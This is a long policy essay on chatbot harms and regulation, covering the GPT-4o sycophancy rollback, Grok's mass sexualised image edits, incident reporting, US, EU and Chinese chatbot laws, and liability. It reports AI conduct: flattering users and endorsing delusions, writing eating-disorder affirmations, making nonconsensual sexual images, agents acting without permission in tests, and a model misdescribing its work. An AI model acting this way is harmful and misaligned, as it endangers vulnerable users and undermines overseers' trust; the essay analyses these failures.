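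A useful signal can do damage if it is given too much weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the ratings signal gives them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they had a similar effect, weakening the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

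OpenAI had some warning. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted these results over its testers' unease. A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would still have measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery.

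The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea they gave it, including delusions. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, somebody pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

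By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days from the start of the rollout.

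ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT‑4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the rate OpenAI estimated six months later, about 750,000 of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent in an ordinary week. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

OpenAI responded quickly once the model was public, but it could have avoided the incident by listening to its testers. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle changes. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, over how the model behaved and described its work, suggests that the promise to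 block launches had some effect. But in August 2025, four months after the rollback, Shen and colleagues still found ChatGPT responding badly to psychotic statements, so testing for sycophancy evidently didn't cover everything that could encourage a delusion.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on X, the social network xAI also owns. Users could tell it to alter a stranger's photo, and it would post the result publicly. Some were using it to undress women in photos by May 2025, so xAI had months of warning. On 31 December, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

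They used AI models to classify 525,000 of these images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, as it was then called, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and judged 65% of them sexualised, which implies about three million in all. Its definition was broader, including men and children and counting people in swimwear. The Center didn't assess whether the subjects had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so three million isn't a count of victims.

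The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Vergnolle writes that Grok made "at least" that many images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is a central estimate. Sampling error alone puts the range at roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

Most of these images probably wouldn't have existed without Grok, though part of the harm might have happened anyway because people could already make such images with other tools. Conger and colleagues report that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and images aren't directly comparable, but Grok produced far more images than that. Grok was also built into a network where the victims' friends and colleagues could see the results.

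On 3 January, Reuters described a flood of images that Grok had edited to show real people in revealing clothing. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement, a measure as misleading for X as user approval had been for OpenAI, and did not mention the images. X first restricted image generation on 8 January, limiting it to paying users. At the average rate of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, a restriction on 3 January could have prevented up to a million of them. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer make such edits and that X would block some image generation by location, DW reported.

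The restrictions also left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images with leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its separate app and website continued to make sexual images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said outright that the subjects hadn't consented.

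Regulators reacted within days. Britain's Ofcom, which can fine X up to 10% of its global revenue, contacted the company on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot before X announced its wider restrictions.

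Decisions have taken much longer. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken privacy law. But on 14 October Ofcom was still deciding whether X had complied with its duties, and the Commission's investigation remained open in early December. Ofcom also couldn't investigate image creation in the standalone Grok app, because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. Even so, under pressure from Ofcom, SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, stopped the app from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and later restricted pornography there for British users.

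Vergnolle found that X had also failed to assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, although it had built the chatbot into its network. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item".

### A procedure for responding

A company that prepares for both kinds of failure could respond in this order.

1. Rank the incident by how severe the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. X could delete an image but couldn't recall copies that people had saved, so it needed to act before it understood the cause.
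2. Contain the harm with the fastest available control. OpenAI changed a system prompt. X could have switched off edits of photos of people on the first day and left the rest of Grok running.
3. Roll back the model if an update caused the fault and the old version was safer. If the fault lies in a feature, restrict it in every product that offers it. X's early fix left the app and website open.
4. Tell the people affected. OpenAI published an explanation, but its account mentions no direct message to users who had received bad advice during those five days. For Grok, the victims were often strangers to the chatbot, so X would have had to trace the original photos and contact their owners.
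5. Find the cause, including why people inside the company let the fault through. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, likened OpenAI's second account to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a system fails.
6. Add a test that would have caught the fault, and make it broader than the original example. A test that only asks Grok for bikinis would pass a model that still makes leotards.

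The company should decide beforehand who can order the second step at night or on a holiday. It should also accept some false alarms, because pausing photo edits for a day inconveniences users only slightly if the reports turn out to be exaggerated, and the company can restore the feature afterwards.

Even a perfect response to an incident comes after somebody has been hurt. When the EU's ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent took effect in December, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough" (Axadle, *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*). She is right about such images, but quick correction is more useful for faults such as excessive flattery, which testers may struggle to define in advance.

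### When the fix upsets people who depend on the model

A rollback can hurt users too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. Some users of the companion app Replika described something like grief in 2023, after its maker abruptly removed erotic role-play.

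Such protests show that some people are really distressed, but not how many or for how long. OpenAI's estimate for heightened attachment, about 1.2 million users a week in October 2025, gives a rough idea of how many people might be affected. Most may adapt within days, but a few may have been using the chatbot to get through a crisis, and to them a sudden change in its tone could feel like rejection.

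When a company replaces a model routinely, it can announce the date weeks ahead, keep the old model available for a while, and let users export their conversations. If a model encourages delusions or self-harm, the company should skip these steps and replace it immediately, because the users most attached to it may be those it endangers most. It should still take care with those users by explaining the change inside the chat and offering a route to human help.

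### Public databases and their gaps

Other companies can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of AI incidents, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

That is a 55% rise, but it doesn't show that AI became more dangerous. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by 60% between April and October 2025, and journalists were paying more attention. The database relies largely on published reports, so it over-represents dramatic cases in countries with an active press and rarely includes harms that happen quietly in private chats. The way incidents are counted is also arbitrary, since millions of Grok images can be recorded as one incident or many. Schwab and colleagues treat such figures as an indicator of a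 rising pattern, not a complete picture. A risk manager can use the database to find harms to put on a risk register, but not to estimate how likely they are.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports can fill some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

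The Act's voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, their rights, property or the environment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower reporting requirement. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires their developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause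 over $1 billion in damage. They also include loss of control of a model that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

Neither incident in this section would fit California's definition. The Grok images might fit Europe's, as a breach of fundamental rights. The GPT-4o update would fit Europe's only if it had seriously harmed somebody's health, and OpenAI would first have to learn of the harm.

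Gomez and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, compared the two laws and identified three gaps. Neither law requires companies to report near misses, and neither has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. If a chatbot's wrong doses made 400 children sick for a day, each in a different town, no single case would be serious enough to report, although together they would reveal a dangerous fault. Companies also have no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm is irreversible, which was the main reason for urgency with Grok.

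### What aviation-style reporting would add

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misread an approach procedure near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew, who hadn't heard the warning, made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people on board died.

The United States then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

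A similar system for chatbots could have collected the concerns of OpenAI's testers before the GPT-4o launch. Other developers could also have learned from it that training on thumbs-up ratings may produce flattery. At present, developers learn about such problems when someone chooses to publish them. OpenAI did so after the rollback, and two developers and Britain's AI Security Institute did so in July 2026, when they reported that agents had acted without permission during tests.

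The comparison has limits, because pilots have a personal interest in preventing the next crash, while an AI company may see a near miss as a commercial secret or as evidence for a future lawsuit. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Confidentiality should protect the employee who reports a fault, but not a company that knew about it and left the feature running. Near-miss reports would therefore work best if companies also had to report serious harm, and if a body separate from the regulator read the near-miss reports and looked for the same fault at several companies.

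## What laws and regulators require of chatbots

Reporting duties apply after something has gone wrong, while other laws govern how companies build and offer chatbots. Whether one of these other laws covers a product depends on what people use it for, how closely it resembles a companion, how old the user is, or how capable the underlying model is. One product can meet several of these conditions.

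| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, disclosure | Use: the system talks directly to people | Make clear that it is AI, unless that is obvious | August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Singapore's info card | Use: a generative chatbot open to the public | Publish a short card on abilities, safety, data and complaints | Voluntary | None |
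| New York, Article 47 | Likeness to a companion | Respond to signs of suicide risk; repeat every three hours that it isn't human | November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | Likeness to a companion | Respond to signs of suicide risk; remind known minors every three hours | January 2026 | Lawsuits by users |
| China's rules on human-like services | Likeness to a companion | Disclose that it is AI; guard against dependence; protect minors | July 2026 | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
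| California, SB 1119 | Likeness to a companion, and age | Determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor | Mostly July 2027 | Lawsuits by prosecutors and harmed children |
| New York, Article 48 | Age | Withhold twelve features from minors | January 2027 | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Capability | Document the model; for the most powerful, test for severe risks and reduce them | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

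### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

None of these rules were available when Italy's data protection authority became the first national regulator to stop ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, it used European privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training models on the data, hadn't properly informed people and didn't check users' ages. It also cited that month's ChatGPT data leak. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to training on personal data, and a page asking users to confirm their age. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

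The suspension produced changes within a month, although a child could get past the new age page by lying. Adults could also get around the suspension itself. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found in a 2023 paper that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that evade national blocks. Regulators can use a suspension to force quick changes, but they can't rely on it to protect people for long.

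### Rules based on use

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make sure people know, no later than their first use, that they are talking to an AI system. Developers must also mark generated text, images and sound in a form that software can detect. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave developers of products already on the market a few extra months to start adding these marks.

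The Act's heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to a list of high-risk uses that includes grading pupils and selecting job applicants. A homework helper that explains algebra isn't on the list, but the duties would apply if a school used it to grade pupils. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the omnibus postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they need to comply. That is a fair reason to postpone a deadline, but schools and employers can keep adopting these tools in the meantime.

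It is less clear whether ChatGPT falls under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers services that carry, store or find other people's content. A chatbot mostly generates its own text, so its search feature is the closest fit. Search engines and platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess their risks every year, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data, but only after the European Commission designates them. In October 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it. A designation could still exclude conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, including many of the most personal ones. Grok's replies on X are easier to classify because X is already a designated platform.

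Singapore relies on voluntary disclosure. Its media regulator, IMDA, wants companies to publish a card that covers what the chatbot can do, how safe and reliable it is, how it uses data and how to report problems. Each part needs at least one specific statement that users can act on, so "we take safety seriously" isn't enough. The company that offers the chatbot is responsible for the card, even if another company built the model. IMDA concedes that people rarely read terms of service, and many may ignore the card too. But journalists and researchers can read it and check whether the company's claims are true, so the card is useful and costs very little.

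### Rules for chatbots that resemble companions

New York's Article 47 covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) limits this to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts tools that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT doesn't meet the definition or that it qualifies for the exemption, although some people use it as a companion.

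California's SB 243 is harder to avoid because it depends on whether a chatbot is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Companies that offer these chatbots must have a published protocol for conversations about suicide. From July 2027, they must also tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, according to another Mondaq briefing. That number will be hard to interpret because a high count could mean that many users are in distress, that the company's system detects distress well, or that it raises many false alarms.

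China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 required companies to remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use. It also required a guardian's consent before a child could use a service for emotional companionship, and required a person to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Human help could be much better than an automated referral, but it is hard to provide at scale. ChatGPT may have about 1.8 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning. A service with that many would need 22,500 full-time staff if each takeover lasted half an hour.

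### Rules based on the user's age

In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Assembly, 2025). It would have prohibited making companion chatbots available to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, among other things. Newsom feared that the bill might keep minors off chatbots altogether. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which allows operators to let minors use their chatbots under detailed conditions.

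The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to turn off long-term memory and push notifications for minors by default. It also limits minors to an hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

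The law includes a sensible safeguard for children whose parents may be dangerous. When a suicide threat is credible and imminent, the operator can alert a linked parent only if this wouldn't risk serious harm to the child, or it can connect the child directly to a crisis line. The time limit is less carefully drafted, because it has no exception for a teenager in the middle of a crisis.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California law may therefore require less protection for minors than it did in 2026, although companies can keep their existing safeguards.

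New York's Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, applies to almost any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers. Customer service and research tools are exempt only if they can't discuss anything else. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve features that operators must withhold from minors:

- *Presenting itself as a person:* suggesting that it is human, alive or has emotions; implying a personal or professional relationship or a role of authority; offering personal opinions or emotional appeals; or deceiving minors about its mechanical nature.
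- *Building attachment:* flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions about emotions; using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before; or other features simulating companionship that the attorney general identifies by regulation.
- *Causing more direct harm:* promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; putting engagement above safety guardrails; or producing sexually explicit material.

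The restriction on old information could make some children less safe. OpenAI's safety summaries let ChatGPT take account of a suicidal remark from an earlier conversation, but the New York text has no exception for these summaries. California's definition of long-term memory exempts information necessary for a child's safety, and New York should copy that exemption.

Supporters of the New York law argue that children move from discussing homework with a chatbot to discussing personal subjects without noticing that their relationship with it has changed. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) claims that they then tend to treat its answers as advice from a trusted friend. The Indian Express reports that Hochul's office cited Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion and 52% use one regularly. These figures show wide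 exposure but do not measure how many teenagers are harmed.

Business groups think the law covers far too much. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) warned in May that an earlier draft would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) objected that the bill would eliminate tutoring that adapts to the pupil. It also proposed covering only children under 13, in line with federal privacy law. But the best-known deaths that families have linked to chatbots, which helped prompt these laws, were of boys aged 14 and 16, who would not be covered. The objection about tutoring is stronger, since a tutor has a kind of professional relationship with a pupil and needs to remember what the pupil found difficult.

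### Rules based on the model's capability

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to the developer, whatever product the model is used in. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its developer must also test the model, reduce severe risks and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

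In the United States, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will also require safety plans starting in January 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025).

Such laws are rare elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the relevant provisions they found were legally binding, and only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. They also describe a dispute over whether EU rules will protect people in other countries. A developer can sell one model everywhere and give only European customers the full paperwork. But if it has to change the model itself to comply, selling the safer version worldwide may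 cost less than building a separate one for each market.

It makes sense to base legal duties about weapons or hacking on a model's capability, because the danger grows with it. But capability is a poor guide to emotional harm, since a fairly weak model that maintains a romantic persona could harm a lonely teenager more than a far more capable model that writes code.

### Washington and the states

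No federal statute sets comparable rules for chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2023 it opened an investigation into OpenAI over data security and false statements about people. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. Such orders gather information and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. A year later an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also conducting a wider investigation of AI developers.

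The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement asserting that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The executive order also asked for a legislative proposal that would leave child safety laws alone, so the chatbot laws in New York and California are unlikely to be its main targets.

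Technology companies want one national standard for AI. Their trade group estimates that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. The group's argument about small companies is more persuasive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can test different approaches while Congress fails to act.

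After Democrats won both houses in November 2026, a compromise became more likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI developers, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Even the original version preserved state protections for minors. A chatbot company would be unwise to delay preparing for the January and July deadlines in the hope that Congress will cancel them.

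At the White House on 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. These measures could be useful, but the accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

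### The three-hour reminder

Under the proportionality test, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. New York's three-hour reminder may be meant to prevent deception and to interrupt long sessions, but it isn't very suitable for either purpose. Most users already know that they are talking to software. The health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that reminding isolated people that their only confidant isn't real might even distress them. Their concern is plausible, but it wasn't based on an experiment with the New York rule.

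Evidence from social media suggests that reminders rarely shorten use. When TikTok tested a prompt at the 60-minute mark, teenagers' average time on the app fell only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to internal documents made public in a 2024 Kentucky lawsuit. By OpenAI's count, few teenagers use ChatGPT for that long at a stretch, so hardly any would see a second notice. But those few may be at greater risk than most, and a user who starts to believe that a chatbot is a person might benefit from being told otherwise.

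The rule still narrowly passes because the burden on companies and users is tiny. A court might disagree. The trade group NetChoice is challenging New York's separate social media warnings as compelled speech, according to Reuters' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’*, and a federal judge blocked a similar Colorado law in 2025. A notice that states a plain fact about the product should be easier to defend than one that makes a contested claim about mental health.

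SB 1119 requires periodic reminders without setting an interval. This lets companies remind users when a conversation seems to be going wrong, but it makes compliance harder to check. A better rule would set a maximum interval, count total time across chats and require an earlier reminder when there are signs of delusion or dependence.

### Determining every age or protecting everyone

In California, operators can either determine every user's age or treat all users as minors. New York's law has much the same effect, because an operator may offer the twelve features only after checking that a user isn't a minor. Some duty to check is necessary, because a milder rule that protects only users whom the company knows to be children, as SB 243 does, rewards companies for not finding out. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT also kept treating accounts as adult after their users said they were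 13.

Some methods of checking age burden users more than others. For apps, California will rely mainly on an age bracket that the phone's operating system passes on, which reveals little about the user. Someone who opens a chatbot in a web browser may have to show an ID or have their age estimated from their face. New York reduces this burden by requiring companies to offer a choice of methods, at least one of which must either avoid government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Companies must also delete the information immediately after the check.

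Age checks can push people to sites that don't use them. David Lang and colleagues found in 2025 that in American states that required age checks for pornography sites, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest one that didn't rose by 48%. The searches don't show users' ages, and chatbots are different products, but regulators should expect some teenagers to move to services that ignore the law.

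Treating every user as a minor avoids the need for age checks but restricts many more adults. Suppose a chatbot has 90 million adult users and 10 million minors, and an age check misses 10% of the minors and mistakes 2% of the adults for minors. The check would leave 1 million minors unprotected and restrict 1.8 million adults. Treating everyone as a minor would protect those 1 million minors but restrict another 88.2 million adults, or about 88 for each additional minor protected.

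Giving every user the protections meant for children would be reasonable for a helpline referral, which barely inconveniences an adult, but not for a two-hour daily limit. California's option to protect everyone includes that limit, and the operator can't lift it for an adult without actual knowledge of their age. Few large companies will choose this option, so in practice the law requires age checks. The law passes the test where a simple age signal is available. For browsers, the result depends on whether California's final regulations keep a private alternative to showing an ID. Companies should also give adults the protections that barely inconvenience them, since every age check will miss some children.

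### New York's ban on flattery

New York has good reason to restrict sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2025 that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly. Users are therefore unlikely to demand a less flattering product. The study doesn't show that a legal ban would reduce the harm, and no state has enforced one long enough to show whether it would.

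Article 48 bans "flattery or sycophancy" without defining either. Telling a pupil that she solved an equation well is useful feedback, but a cautious company might worry that it counts as flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, asks in Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a court treated each flattering message as a violation, 10,000 messages could cost a company up to $250 million. A court might well refuse to count that way, but a company can't be sure, and its safest response would be to remove all encouragement or exclude teenagers.

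New York's ban is suitable in principle, but as written it fails the necessity test because milder wording was available. The draft that CCIA criticised restricted only chatbots that put flattery above the user's safety, but the final law dropped that qualification. California prohibits praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", which is still vague but clearly allows ordinary encouragement.

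The attorney general can fix much of this through regulations. The regulations could define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief or a harmful plan in order to please the user, and state that accurate praise is allowed. Because no developer can guarantee that a model will never flatter anyone, they could also judge a chatbot by how often it is sycophantic across a set of realistic conversations, compared with informed human advisers.

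## Lawsuits, audits and insurance

New York's list of banned features specifies what a chatbot company must remove before anyone gets hurt. Under liability law, a company that injures someone may have to pay afterwards, so it has a reason to take precautions that legislators didn't think of. The company usually knows its product better than legislators do, so it may also find cheaper precautions. But the strength of this incentive depends on how likely the company thinks injured people are to sue, prove their case and collect.

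### Learned Hand's test

American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner owed a precaution if its burden, *B*, was less than the probability of the loss, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose there is a 40% chance each year that a chatbot's bad advice about prescriptions causes an injury costing $10 million. A check that sends users to a pharmacist before they stop a medicine would cut the chance to 10% and cost $2 million a year, including the inconvenience to users. The check reduces the expected annual loss by 0.30 × $10 million, or $3 million, so under Hand's test the company is negligent if it leaves the check out. If the check cost $3.5 million a year, Hand's test wouldn't require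 it, although the British rule of gross disproportion probably would.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic and mostly ask what a reasonable company would have done. The formula matters more in a company's own decisions, because a company that expects to pay for every injury will add the $2 million check without waiting for a court ruling.

### Where the incentive fails

If only one victim in five can prove that the chatbot caused the injury, the check costs the company $2 million and saves it $600,000 in compensation, so the company will probably leave the check out.

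Causation is hard to prove in the case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, then drew up a plan for stopping her medicine and dismissed her symptoms. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) reports that the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found little of the medicine in her blood. The low level supports the parents' account, but people who take their medicine as prescribed can also die this way. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT shouldn't replace medical care and that newer models recognise urgent situations better.

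A civil claimant generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 1,000 people with some illness would die in a year without chatbots, and 1,300 die with them. Chatbots caused 300 deaths, but the chance that they caused any particular one of the 1,300 is only 23%. If statistics were the only evidence, every family would lose and the companies would pay nothing. Chat logs can help because they may show that a user received bad advice and acted on it within the hour, which is a kind of record few other products keep.

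The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

Lawsuits also miss harm that is spread thinly. If a wrong answer costs ten million people $3 each, the total is $30 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $3. A cheap tribunal helps with larger sums. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because its chatbot had misdescribed the refund rules for bereavement fares. For smaller losses, someone has to combine the claims, either in a class action or in a suit by the state.

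The largest harms can exceed everything a company owns. If a startup worth $1 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million, but the startup's expected loss is $1 million. In *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in October that Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, was bankrupt. The company had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, but it also had significant revenue problems, so it's unclear whether the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy. Whatever the cause, people with later claims can't count on such a company being able to pay.

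### What claimants have to prove

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | An unsafe design caused the injury, even if the company was careful | One federal judge allowed it; OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and fell short of it | Undecided for suicides and crimes |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew of or should have known of | Undecided |
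| Deceptive marketing | Its claims would mislead a reasonable consumer | Nine states have suits pending against OpenAI |

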